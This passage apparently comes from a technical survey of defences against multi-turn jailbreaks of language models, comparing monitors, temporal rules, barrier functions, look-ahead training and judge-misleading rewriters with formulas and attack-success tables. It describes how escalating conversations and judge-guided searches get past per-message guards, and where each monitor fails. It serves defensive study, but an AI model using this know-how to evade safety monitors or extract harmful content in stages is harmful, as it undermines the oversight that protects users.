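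| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 12.5% | 19.6% | 93.3% |

Across all seven attacks, TRACE let through 14.5% and STAIR, the strongest rival, let through 31.4%. STAIR also reasons before it answers, but without a fixed scheme for reading the conversation. Nearly all of TRACE's lead comes from attacks similar to those it had trained on. On the two new methods, the gap was only five goals out of 120 and one out of 120. The better argument for TRACE is in the last column, which shows that STAIR's safety comes with a failure to fully answer almost half of the harmless requests.

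Those harmless requests were single messages, so they don't test how TRACE treats a long, honest conversation on a dangerous subject. Its judgements during attacks do fit the idea that evidence accumulates over a conversation. It detected at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh, while the rate on harmless conversations stayed near zero.

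Miah and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows the 11 signs can try to avoid them, or can write messages that target the reasoning step. The attacks in their tests adapted to the model's replies, but nobody had designed them specifically to defeat TRACE.

### A risk score carried from turn to turn

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, keep numbers between turns. Their defence needs no training, only prompts and a formula. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5, which gives $R_i$. A second check reads the history and calls it safe or unsafe, and a third asks whether the model's last reply might help someone do harm. The risk score for turn $i$ is

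$$F_i = R_i + \Big(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{w_h J_h^2 + w_r J_r^2}$$

where $J_h$ and $J_r$ come from the history check and the reply check at the previous turn. Each is zero if the check found nothing and a fixed positive number if it did, and $w_h$ and $w_r$ are weights. The factor in the large brackets is 1 for a message rated 1, one half for a message rated 3 and zero for a message rated 5. History therefore counts most when the current message looks innocent. A message that is plainly dangerous needs no help from the past.

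The defence adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. Ma, Xu and colleagues describe this as catching a rise, but their condition also holds when all three scores are equal, so a calm conversation that scores 1 every time also gets the penalty. Whether that does any damage depends on the size of the penalty, because the defence answers normally at low scores, answers under safety constraints at middling scores, and refuses at high scores. After one refusal, it refuses every later message in that conversation without checking it.

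The defence cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench goals from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama 3 8B. It also raised refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, by 2.8 points on both models. Against the two rival defences, which were built for single messages and applied at every turn, X-Teaming succeeded between 17.5% and 86.2% of the time.

The permanent refusal helps to explain the first set of numbers, because an attacker who is caught can't try again, and adaptive attacks get much of their strength from retrying. It also makes the XSTest result hard to interpret. XSTest consists of single questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of refusing the rest of a conversation. If the defence wrongly refused 1% of an honest user's messages, about 18% of honest conversations would be cut off by turn 20.

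The reply check also runs after the user has received the reply, and its verdict only takes effect at the next turn. This avoids delaying each reply and works if harm builds up over several turns, but it can't stop a reply that itself completes the harm.

An outside test gave less favourable results. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with per-message guards and a simplified imitation of THRD. The paper's defence has four separate checks and blocks as soon as any one of them detects a problem. One checks the transcript for escalation, and another checks the candidate reply.

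The comparison used two sets of 50 recorded attack conversations, replayed against the same open model. Each cell gives the share of conversations that drew a harmful reply, then the share that the defence blocked before any harm.

| Defence | ActorAttack conversations | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 0% | 74% / 0% |
| Granite Guardian, per message | 20% / 36% | 26% / 66% |
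| THRD-style score | 20% / 28% | 40% / 50% |
| All four checks | 2% / 78% | 14% / 86% |
| Without the transcript check | 4% / 64% | 16% / 72% |
| Without the reply check | 16% / 54% | 32% / 68% |

The single conversation-level score did no better than a good per-message guard on one set and worse on the other. Guida and colleagues blame averaging, which dilutes an isolated warning sign, but the published THRD formula adds the history to the current score without averaging it. Their imitation of THRD also left out the reply check and used hand-set constants, and they do not regard it as a faithful reproduction.

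The results for the team's own four checks are more informative. Without the transcript check, one more conversation in each set drew a harmful reply. Without the reply check, the increase was seven in one set and nine in the other. So the transcript check mostly stopped attacks earlier, including many that would have failed anyway, while the reply check prevented most of the harm. This favours judging replies, but the samples are small and the team wrote its prompts using conversations from the same sets. The full defence gave similar results on a separate batch.

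### A safe region for the conversation

Engineers who control physical machines often use a barrier function to keep a system out of danger. The function $B$ gives a number for every state $s$ the system can be in, positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The controller then allows only actions that satisfy, in a common version,

$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,B(s_t)$$

for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.3$, a system with a margin of 10 may drop to 7, then to 4.9, then to 3.43. It can approach the boundary in ever smaller steps but cannot cross it.

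Hu, Robey and Liu applied this idea to conversations in a defence called a neural barrier function. According to Miah and colleagues, the defence represents the dialogue as a point in a space of embeddings (numerical summaries of text), learns where the safe region ends and filters out drift across that boundary. This is appealing against multi-turn jailbreaks because they escalate slowly in one direction, and a barrier limits movement even while every position so far has been safe.

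The guarantee holds only if the function correctly identifies safe states, and here a network has to learn that from examples. In Miah and colleagues' test, the barrier cut the success rate of ICON, an attack that hides a request inside an authoritative-looking setting, from 86.7% to 7.5%. It cut X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 85.8%. They conclude that the learned boundary transfers to some styles of attack and fails on others. The barrier is a rival to their own method, so they may have set it up poorly, but the gap between the two results is too wide for that to be the whole explanation.

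### Rules that a machine can check

A learned score doesn't tell anyone which turns caused an alarm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, write the forbidden patterns down as formal rules instead. Fifty-eight text matchers, with no language model involved, extract 15 kinds of fact from each turn. Some concern the user (the message pursues a harmful objective, or asks to continue), some the reply (it contains procedural detail, or effectively refuses), and two concern the history. Ten rules then say which combinations are violations. One of them reads

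$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful objective} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{continuation} \wedge Q)\big)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn". $Q$ holds if the reply is not a refusal, has real substance, and includes at least one kind of concrete detail. So the rule forbids a conversation in which the user pursues a harmful objective, then asks the model to go on, and the model does so in detail.

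The program turns each rule into a small machine with two or three states. For this rule, the machine starts out waiting and becomes armed when the user pursues a harmful objective. If the next turn completes the pattern, the machine raises the alarm and stays in that state. Otherwise it goes back to waiting, or remains armed if the user has pursued a harmful objective again. During a live conversation, the system holds back each reply until all ten machines have processed it, and each alarm lists the exact turns and phrases that triggered it.

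Li, Chen and colleagues compared the same rules with four open guard models on 10,075 dialogues from three test sets. The guard models judged each turn separately, and an alarm on any turn counted as an alarm for the dialogue. Here is the best of the four on each set, by a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms.

| Test set | Best guard: caught / false alarms | SpecGuard: caught / false alarms | SpecGuard without its six cross-turn rules: caught |
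|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 62.7% / 3.0% | 98.4% / 2.8% | about 97% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 48.8% / 0.9% | 96.9% / 10.7% | about 88% |
| SafeMTData | 58.3% / 6.5% | 90.7% / 3.6% | about 80% |

The last column follows from the paper's counts of what the cross-turn rules added. These rules caught 381 more dialogues across the three sets and raised 20 more false alarms, which is a very good tradeoff. But SpecGuard keeps most of its lead over the guards without them. The remaining rules can still use facts about the history, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate a single-turn judge from a conversation judge. Still, the order of turns explains less of SpecGuard's success than the paper's argument for temporal rules might suggest.

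The result on SafeMTData is surprising because Corll's pattern matching caught no attacks from the same source, and Corll concluded that detecting such attacks requires a language model. Corll looked for suspicious phrases in users' messages. SpecGuard also checks the replies, where an attack may be obvious even if the user's questions look innocent.

The 10.7% false-alarm rate is not an estimate for general traffic either, because SafeDialBench counts a dialogue as negative if the assistant committed no violation, whether or not the user behaved ordinarily. The team proves that its machines apply the rules exactly, but the proof doesn't cover mistakes in extracting the facts to which the rules are applied. The team also acknowledges that an attacker who studies the matchers can rephrase messages to avoid them. Both rules that the team spells out in full require the user to pursue a harmful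 objective in some message, so neither would flag the halved document, where no message does.

### Blocking at the turn that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the moment that a defender should be looking for. Let $x_t$ be everything up to turn $t$, including the reply that the model has written but the user has not yet seen. Let $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equal 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal $g$. The closure turn is the first turn at which this happens:

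$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

If closure never happens, $t^*$ is infinite. In the halved-document example, closure comes at the second turn if the reply contains the second half. If the model answers with a vague summary instead, the same two questions do not lead to closure. A monitor that reads only the user's messages cannot tell these cases apart, so it must block both or neither.

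Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each reply before delivery and either passes it or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation. They score it by when it blocks. Blocking at $t^*$ earns a reward, and so does leaving a harmless conversation alone. Blocking a harmless conversation costs $c_{\text{fp}}$, and missing the closure turn costs $c_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking an attacker too early, at turn $\eta < t^*$, costs

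$$c_{\text{early}}\,\big(1-\phi(\eta, t^*)\big)$$

where $\phi$ measures how much of the conversation's legitimate use survived. One version is $\phi = \eta/t^*$. For a document in ten parts, a block at the ninth turn then costs a tenth of $c_{\text{early}}$, and a block at the second costs eight tenths.

These costs imply a threshold. Suppose the monitor thinks that the present reply completes the harm with probability $p$ and that the conversation is otherwise harmless to the end. With rewards $u_{\text{hit}}$ and $u_{\text{ben}}$ for a timely block and an undisturbed conversation, it should block if

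$$p > \frac{u_{\text{ben}}+c_{\text{fp}}}{u_{\text{ben}}+c_{\text{fp}}+u_{\text{hit}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss costs 10 and everything else counts 1, the threshold is 2/13, or about 15%.

Like Anthropic's exchange classifier, TurnGate judges the current reply using the conversation as context. But it looks for the point where the conversation as a whole becomes enough to do harm, whether or not the reply itself looks harmful. This partly answers the objection about a document that leaks in ten parts, because on this definition the first nine parts are not yet enough.

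That holds for the attacker described in the definition. An attacker who already knows one of the parts needs only nine, and the monitor cannot detect that prior knowledge.

Training such a monitor requires conversations with a known closure turn, so Shen and colleagues generated them. An automated attacker pursued 200 harmful goals in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity against commercial models, trying different lines of questioning and backing out of dead ends. After each reply, a separate evaluator checked whether the attacker had enough information for its goal, and the search stopped once it did. For comparison, the same agent gathered information for 400 harmless goals that share the technical vocabulary. With 20 runs per goal, this produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The team then trained Qwen3 4B on the turn labels and refined it with reinforcement learning that rewarded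 each decision based on its timing.

Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors while keeping over-refusal low. They also report that it generalises to other subjects, attack methods and protected models, and performs well both on recorded dialogues and against live, adaptive attackers. Its advantage over monitors that do not see the reply fits their argument about the summary and the full answer.

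The labels also contain an assumption about users' goals. Closure is relative to the goal $g$, so a user without a harmful goal never reaches it. In the game with auditors, only the attacker's conversation has a closure turn, even though the auditor's transcript is identical. The harmless dialogues in the training data share the attackers' vocabulary but pursue different, safe goals, so their content eventually distinguishes them from attacks. This makes them harder to classify than small talk but easier than the auditor's conversations.

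## The case for choosing replies by what they lead to

TurnGate waits for the reply that completes the harm, so it works only if the monitor detects that reply. A defender who doubts the monitor will do so has a reason to act earlier. In the halved-document game, if the later refusal fails more than one time in nine, the defender does better to withhold even the harmless first half from a known attacker. A look-ahead defence applies the same reasoning to every reply, even when the user's purpose is unknown.

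### What an early answer is worth

Take a request that is harmless in itself, but whose answer an attacker needs in order to get something harmful later. The user is an attacker with probability 0.05. Helping a legitimate user is worth 1, a later harmful reply costs 30, and refusing now is worth 0. (The numbers are invented, and every attacker who gets the answer goes on to the harmful request.)

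If the later check always fails, answering now is worth

$$0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 30 = 0.95 - 1.5 = -0.55$$

so the defender should refuse, even though 19 users in 20 are legitimate. If the later check catches 80% of attackers and raises no false alarms, answering is worth

$$0.95 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 30 = 0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$$

and the defender should help. The request and the users are the same in both cases. The only difference is how well a check works that has not yet run. The check doesn't even have to be very good, since answering breaks even once it catches about 37% of attackers. False alarms reduce the value of answering, but slowly. If the check also ruined the conversation for one legitimate user in five, answering would still be worth $0.95 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.46$.

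A defender can usually do more than answer or refuse. Suppose a narrower answer is worth 0.7 to a legitimate user and lets only one in five attackers continue.

| Reply now | Later check always fails | Later check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | −0.55 | **0.65** |
| Narrower answer | **0.365** | 0.605 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

When the check is useless, a defender that looks ahead gives the narrower answer instead of the full one and gains 0.915 per request. A good check makes the full answer best again, and the defender does better than it could through caution alone.

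### When looking ahead adds nothing

Let $u(h,r)$ be what reply $r$ is worth by itself after history $h$, and let $W(h,r)$ be what the defender can expect from the rest of the conversation if it gives that reply. A defender that judges single replies maximises $u$, and a look-ahead defender maximises the sum:

$$\max_r\, u(h,r) \qquad\text{against}\qquad \max_r\, \big[u(h,r) + W(h,r)\big]$$

Both choose the same reply if $W$ is equal for all replies, or if no alternative gains more in $W$ than it loses in $u$.

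In the example, answering beats refusing by 0.95 in $u$. Refusing can only catch up by preventing later harm. If $f_1$ is the chance that an attacker gets the harmful reply after an answer and $f_0$ the chance after a refusal, refusing gains $0.05 \times 30 \times (f_1 - f_0)$ in $W$. Looking ahead therefore changes the decision only if

$$f_1 - f_0 > \frac{0.95}{1.5} \approx 63\%$$

A reliable later check makes both chances zero, so the condition fails. Looking ahead helps a defender who expects to make mistakes later, but the defender in Wen and colleagues' theorem replies safely after every possible history, so it never needs to refuse a harmless request because of what might follow.

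The condition also fails if the early answer makes no difference to the attacker. If the harmful request succeeds every time, with or without the first answer, then $f_1$ and $f_0$ are both 100%, and refusing the harmless request loses the legitimate users' 0.95 without preventing anything. The same holds if the first answer is on the first page of a web search. An early refusal also can't be justified if attackers are rare enough, whatever they do later. With these payoffs, the limit is one attacker in 31 users, or about 3.2%.

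To apply the condition, the defender has to estimate how often its later check will fail, and the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the check catches 80% of attackers but the defender believes it catches 20%. The defender calculates a value of −0.25 for answering, so it refuses and gives up 0.65 per request. If it makes the opposite mistake, it answers and loses 0.25, so in this example the defender loses more by being too pessimistic.

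### Simulating the attacker's next moves

A defender also needs to forecast what attackers will try next. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu do this by simulating attacks. Their defence, the Purple Agent, plays both attacker and defender, which security teams call "red" and "blue". It explores possible prompts with rapidly-exploring random trees, a method engineers developed to plan robot movements. The method picks a random point, finds the nearest point it has already reached, and takes a step from there towards the random one. Here the points are prompts, and the distance between two prompts measures how much they differ in meaning.

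The defence works through each new prompt as follows.

1. If the prompt is close to any prompt in the agent's memory, the agent blocks it.
2. Otherwise the model replies. If the reply is a jailbreak, the agent stores the prompt as dangerous.
3. If the reply is safe or a redirect, the agent simulates several prompts that an attacker might send next and tries them on the model. It stores those that produce a jailbreak.

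With $M$ for the stored prompts and $d$ for distance, the agent blocks a prompt $p$ if

$$\min_{q \in M} d(p,q) \le H$$

Han and Zhu set the radius $H$ to 0.35, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.94. Prompts with the same meaning score close to 1, so the agent blocks little besides close variations.

Only the third step looks ahead. Its results come too late to change the reply the model has just given, but they affect which later prompts the agent blocks. In terms of the example, the Purple Agent answers now and improves the later check, which is the better of the two remedies if it works.

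In the experiments, an automated attacker searched for jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V3, an open model, with and without the defence. One version of the attacker searched evenly, and a guided version concentrated on branches where simulated continuations had succeeded. The table shows the average number of successful jailbreaks over five runs.

| Attacker's rounds | Even search: undefended / defended | Guided search: undefended / defended |
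|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 / 4.2 | 17.0 / 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 / 7.2 | 46.4 / 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 / 13.3 | 79.0 / 39.4 |

The Purple Agent defence removed about three quarters of the even search's successes at every budget. Its effect on the guided search shrank as the attacker got more rounds, from 71% fewer successes at 50 rounds to 50% fewer at 200. The guided search did slightly worse with 200 rounds against the defence than with 100 rounds against no defence, so the defence roughly doubled the number of rounds it needed. On the other three models, the defence cut the guided search's successes at 100 rounds by between 20% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 42% (Qwen-Plus).

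These results compare the whole agent with no defence, so they do not show how much the simulation contributed. At 200 rounds against the guided search, the agent made an average of 9.6 blocks because of simulated jailbreaks and 9.6 because of real ones. A defence that only remembered past jailbreaks might have achieved much of the reduction.

The attacker in these tests used the same kind of search as the defender's simulation. This is the easiest case to forecast, because the defender has the right model of its opponent. An attacker using another method might try jailbreaks that the simulation never explores.

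A bigger problem for the case for looking ahead is that each query in the published algorithm is a single prompt. The model receives only that prompt, so a path through the tree is a series of related prompts, not a conversation. Han and Zhu motivate the defence with a redirect that an attacker exploits one message later, but that danger depends on the model receiving its own earlier reply, which never happens in this algorithm. The experiment therefore tests whether a defender can block variations on a dangerous prompt, but not whether it can foresee where a conversation is going.

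The tests included no benign prompts either. An attacker's search produced all the prompts in the simulated runs, so the small number of blocks doesn't measure the effect on ordinary users. Han and Zhu nonetheless cite it as evidence that the defence does not indiscriminately reduce the model's usefulness. The rule depends only on how close a prompt is to a stored one, so it would treat a novelist's question the same way as an attacker's. The algorithm also never removes a prompt from memory, so the blocked area can only grow.

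### Training a model on how conversations end

A defender can also look ahead during training, when there is time to play a conversation to its end. The model then learns which replies tend to lead to trouble and doesn't have to simulate the rest of a conversation while a user waits.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacking model and a defending model in alternation, on conversations of up to five turns. To judge a reply in the middle of a conversation, they sample a second reply to the same history, let the conversation continue separately from each, and score the two endings. With $s$ for the history including the user's latest message, $r$ and $r'$ for the two replies, and $e$ and $e'$ for the endings, training minimises

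$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right] - \big[R(e)-R(e')\big]\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the defender before and after the update, $R$ is a reward that combines safety and helpfulness, and $\eta$ sets how far one update may move the model. The first bracketed term measures how much the update has shifted the model's preference from $r'$ to $r$, and the second measures how much better the conversation ended after $r$ than after $r'$. The loss is zero when the two match.

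Suppose a full answer led to an ending worth −0.5 and a narrower one led to an ending worth 0.7, a difference of −1.2. With $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero when the odds of the full answer against the narrower one have fallen to $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%, of their original value. The model learns to prefer the narrower answer even if both looked harmless when it gave them.

Guo and colleagues use the reward of a single ending as an estimate of $W$, because separate models that predict future rewards often do badly in long conversations. But this estimate is noisy, since the same reply could have led to a different ending. They also build the training pairs from the best and worst trajectories they sample, so part of the gap in reward between two replies will be luck.

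Guo and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, for three rounds, and the success rate of their strongest attacker fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The rate was 48.5% and 52.5% for two earlier methods that also train against an automated attacker. Attacks the defender had not trained on also succeeded less often, falling from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RedQueen. Scores on two tests of general helpfulness hardly changed. The results on over-refusal conflict, because Guo and colleagues list an error score on XSTest that improved from 0.283 to 0.231 but also report a 5.62% increase in over-refusal.

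Playing conversations to the end requires processing a reported 2,158 tokens, 20% more than the 1,792 processed when training on the last turn alone. (The paper gives the increase as 17%, which is its share of the new total.) The comparison with the two earlier methods doesn't isolate the effect of future rewards, because those methods differ from MTSA in other ways too.

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, use a search tree in place of paired endings. An automated attacker explores many conversations with the model, and the tree records for each point how often the attacker passed through it ($N$) and how many of those conversations ended in a jailbreak ($Q$). A point counts as high-risk if

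$$\frac{Q}{N} > \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$. At each high-risk point, and at the end of each successful attack, the model writes a safer version of its own reply. Training then makes the safer version more likely than the original. The resulting defence is called MUSE-D.

The ratio measures how dangerous a position is, but not whether the reply made it so. Suppose six of ten conversations through some point end in a jailbreak. If a different reply at that point would also have led to six jailbreaks in ten, replacing the reply doesn't reduce the risk. MTSA makes the right comparison, between two replies to the same history, but from few samples. MUSE-D has more samples, but they don't include what would have happened after the safer reply.

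### Does training on the earlier turns help?

The May 2026 credit-assignment paper by He and colleagues contains the most direct test. For the defence, they sorted the replies at turns that their removal test had marked as critical into two groups. A reply that was already harmful, and the last reply of every successful attack, counted as direct harm. A reply that looked harmless but had helped the attack counted as latent risk.

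He and colleagues obtained 4,777 direct-harm turns and 2,248 latent-risk turns from 4,464 successful attack conversations. A language model rewrote the replies in both groups, and the defender learned to prefer the rewritten versions. Direct-harm replies became refusals or safe alternatives. Latent-risk replies remained helpful, like the narrower answer in the example, but left out details that would make later misuse easier and stated which uses were legitimate. They contrast this treatment of latent-risk replies with MUSE-D, which they say often pushes risky intermediate replies towards refusal.

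The rewriting model was given the attacker's goal, so it could cut exactly the details that this attacker needed. The defender has to learn from such examples when to narrow an answer in a live conversation, where the goal is hidden and the same history might come from someone with a legitimate use for the details.

Both teams compared training with and without the earlier turns. Yan and colleagues used standard preference training as the version without earlier turns, and it does not single out risky intermediate turns.

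| Model and team | Attack | Before training | Without earlier turns | With earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Yan and colleagues | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| | MUSE's own attack | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Yan and colleagues | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| | MUSE's own attack | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, He and colleagues | ActorAttack | 47.2% | 17.6% | 15.7% |
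| | MUSE's own attack | 51.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| | He and colleagues' own attack | 87.8% | 10.1% | 9.4% |

The small average gain that He and colleagues attribute to earlier intervention is a difference of three successful attempts. The three attacks, each tried on 159 goals, succeeded 46 times in total without the latent-risk turns and 43 times with them, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The result makes sense if looking ahead only prevents harm that the later check would let through. Training on direct-harm turns alone had already cut the average success rate to below 10%, so there was little left to prevent. In the MUSE results, the one large gain (from 38.5% to 14.5%) came where standard training still failed often. Standard training worked well on Llama 3 8B, and the gains there were three points or less. But a weak later check does not guarantee a large gain. On the same Qwen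 model, MUSE's own attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time after training on the earlier turns.

A narrower answer should still give legitimate users most of what they asked for, but neither comparison measures whether it does. He and colleagues conclude that their defence avoids unnecessary over-refusal, but none of their defence benchmarks tests whether it refuses harmless requests. They tested general ability instead. The largest difference was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the defender scored 35.6% with the latent-risk turns and 32.0% without them. That is a gap of about 16 of the 448 questions, which is also within the range of chance.

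### Changing what the attacker learns from a reply

An early reply can help attackers even if it contains none of the content they want, because it shows how the model reacted to the last message. Automated attackers often pass each reply to a judge model, which scores how close the attack has come to its goal, and use the score to revise the next message. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make that score unreliable.

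D-Judge is a small language model that rewrites every reply before the user receives it, aiming to keep the meaning but make the reply look more harmful to a judge. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. If the check fails, D-Judge tries again, up to five times. It was trained on pairs of replies with the same meaning that Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, had scored differently, and it learned to turn the lower-scoring version into the higher-scoring one.

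In the attacks that Gong and colleagues model, the attacker moves to the next turn when a reply's score exceeds the best so far, or when it runs out of attempts at the current turn. It stops once a score reaches the maximum. Suppose a harmless first reply deserves 2 out of 5 but its rewritten version scores 4. A later reply that deserves 3 is real progress, but the attacker will see it as a step back and change course. If the rewritten version of a harmless early reply scores 5, the attacker stops and wrongly counts the attack as a success.

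This is a look-ahead defence because the defender chooses the wording of a harmless reply by its effect on the attacker's later messages. The defender treats all replies alike, so it never has to estimate whether the user is an attacker, and it withholds nothing.

The team tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with 159 HarmBench goals and five multi-turn attacks. It cut the average attack success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best of the other defences, a guard model that judges single turns, lowered the rate to 40.4%, and the neural barrier function, which follows the conversation, lowered it to only 50.2%. The team scored the model's original replies, not the rewritten ones, so D-Judge could not lower the rate simply by misleading the scoring judge.

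Most of this effect comes from misdirecting the search, but some of it depends on the attacker stopping too early. X-Teaming succeeded on 17.0% of goals when it stopped at a top score and 30.8% when it was allowed to continue, compared with 73.0% without the defence. A version of D-Judge trained to make replies look *less* harmful also worked, reducing the attacker's success rate to 34.8% and making it use more attempts. Whether the score is too high or too low matters less than the attacker's reliance on a wrong score.

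D-Judge also reduced the success rates of two single-turn attacks that search for one successful prompt, from 64.0% to 30.0% and from 80.2% to 36.0%. So D-Judge defends against attackers who use a judge to guide their search, and it helps against multi-turn jailbreaks because many of them search this way.

### Information the attacker can do without

An attacker who reads the defender's replies can tell apart points in the game tree that differ only in those replies. If a defence hid that difference completely, the attacker would have to choose its messages as if it had planned them all in advance. Hiding the difference can achieve no more than this, because a rational attacker who distrusts the replies can always follow a fixed plan instead.

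In the halved-document game, reading the reply gained the attacker only half a point over a fixed plan. An attacker that believes a false signal can lose much more. If it mistakes the first reply for the whole document, it stops after one message and ends with −1.

The reported 8.6% reflects this kind of misplaced trust, so it applies to attackers who believe their judges. A rational attacker would not even lose the half point, since D-Judge preserves the meaning of each reply and anyone who understands the reply still learns what happened. A human attacker can score the replies by reading them, without a judge model. The defence also worked less well with other judges than with GPT-4o. With a stricter scoring prompt, X-Teaming's success rate under the defence was 6.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, 25.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. Without the defence, the rates differed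 much less (51.6%, 59.8% and 65.2%). Better judges should weaken the defence further. However, telling the judge that replies might have been rewritten did not help the attacker, whose success rate stayed at 17.0%.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to help if the attacker prepares its prompts on another model and does not refine them against the defended one. Feng and colleagues' attacker, for example, plans its attack in advance, so D-Judge would have no score to distort.

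The rewriting also affects legitimate users, though not much by the team's measures. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. A language model scores that test, so D-Judge may have lowered the score without making the replies worse. Scores on a test of following exact instructions, which doesn't need a language model as judge, stayed within one point out of 100. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary conversations, which adds about four seconds to a 500-token reply.

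D-Judge's rewriting would also cause more false alarms for anyone who runs a safety filter over its replies, such as a company that built a product on the model. In a test of single replies, 58.4% of the rewrites kept the original meaning but changed Llama Guard's verdict from safe to unsafe. A defender who also wants to use an output classifier should therefore run it before the rewriting.

*HoneyTrap* (2026) goes further and uses several cooperating agents to lure attackers into a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a real target. A decoy reply can leave out information that a faithful rewrite has to keep. An attacker who receives plausible but useless content may build on it for many turns, and may not discover the deception until it tries to use the content.

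But a decoy harms a legitimate user who receives it by mistake. Suppose the defender values giving such a user a false answer at −2, wasting an attacker's time at 1, and refusing at 0. If a share $b$ of the recipients are attackers, the average value of a decoy is $b - 2(1-b) = 3b - 2$, so it beats a refusal only if more than two thirds of them are attackers. At the 5% of the earlier example, the value would be −1.85. A defender therefore needs strong evidence from the conversation so far before using a decoy. Users who know about the decoys, whether or not they are attackers, will also start to doubt the model's real answers.

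## How much earlier turns matter: the measurements

The three views differ partly on a factual question, which is how much a late harmful reply depends on the early turns. If it depends heavily on them, a defender gains by judging those turns or answering them differently. If the last message would have drawn the same reply on its own, the model has a single-message weakness that happened to appear late in a conversation.

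### Replaying the end of an attack

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much earlier turns matter by replaying recorded attacks without the attacker's earliest messages. They sent the remaining messages word for word in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies, and looked for the smallest number of recent messages that still reached the original score.

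Let $v_j$ be the attack's score at turn $j$, and let $\tilde v_{j,k}$ be the score when only the last $k$ messages up to that turn are replayed. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for small drops in the score, the effective horizon is

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\,k \in \{1,\dots,j\} : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \varepsilon\,\}$$

Dividing the horizon by $j$ gives a ratio that is comparable across attacks of different lengths. In one of their examples, a five-turn attack scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. The last message alone scored 4 on replay and the last two together scored 5, so the horizon is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. With a tolerance of one point, the horizon would have been 1.

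The team measured two kinds of attack on 200 harmful requests, with at most five turns each. X-Teaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o as the scoring judge. TROJail, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to attack, targeted Llama 3.1 8B, with a HarmBench classifier as the judge.

Successful two-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1. If a share $p$ of the attacks needed only the last message, the average is

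$$0.5\,p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.5\,p$$

so $p$ is 54% for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. For longer attacks the average was between about 0.5 and 0.6. Few X-Teaming attacks had lasted five turns, so the team ran 1,500 requests to get more of them. The 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, or about 2.6 messages out of five.

Failed attacks gave similar figures. For X-Teaming attacks that peaked at a score of 4, Wei and colleagues measured the horizon at the first turn with that score. The average ratio was 0.73 when that turn was the second and 0.53 when it was the fifth.

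This is roughly consistent with the removal test by He and colleagues, in which deleting an earlier turn made the final reply safe 47.1% of the time. Their test could delete a turn from the middle, while the replays only cut from the beginning, so a long horizon may still contain messages that have no effect.

### Failed replays and lucky ones

Because the model writes new replies, even a replay of the whole attack can score lower than the original, which leaves the horizon undefined. Wei and colleagues do not report how often this happened or whether their averages exclude these attacks.

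This could change the results noticeably. If 20% of five-turn attacks were unrecoverable and the average of 0.51 omits them, counting them as needing their whole history would raise the average to $0.8 \times 0.51 + 0.2 = 0.61$. If 20% of two-turn attacks were also omitted, the share that needed only the last message would fall from 54% to 43% of all two-turn successes.

The horizon also depends on chance, because it is set by the shortest replay that works, and that replay may have worked by luck. In an extreme case, earlier messages have no effect, and every replay has a one-in-five chance of success, whatever its length. The average omits attacks for which no replay works.

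| Turns in the attack | Measured ratio | Ratio if every replay works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 and 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 | about 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 4 | about 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.56 |
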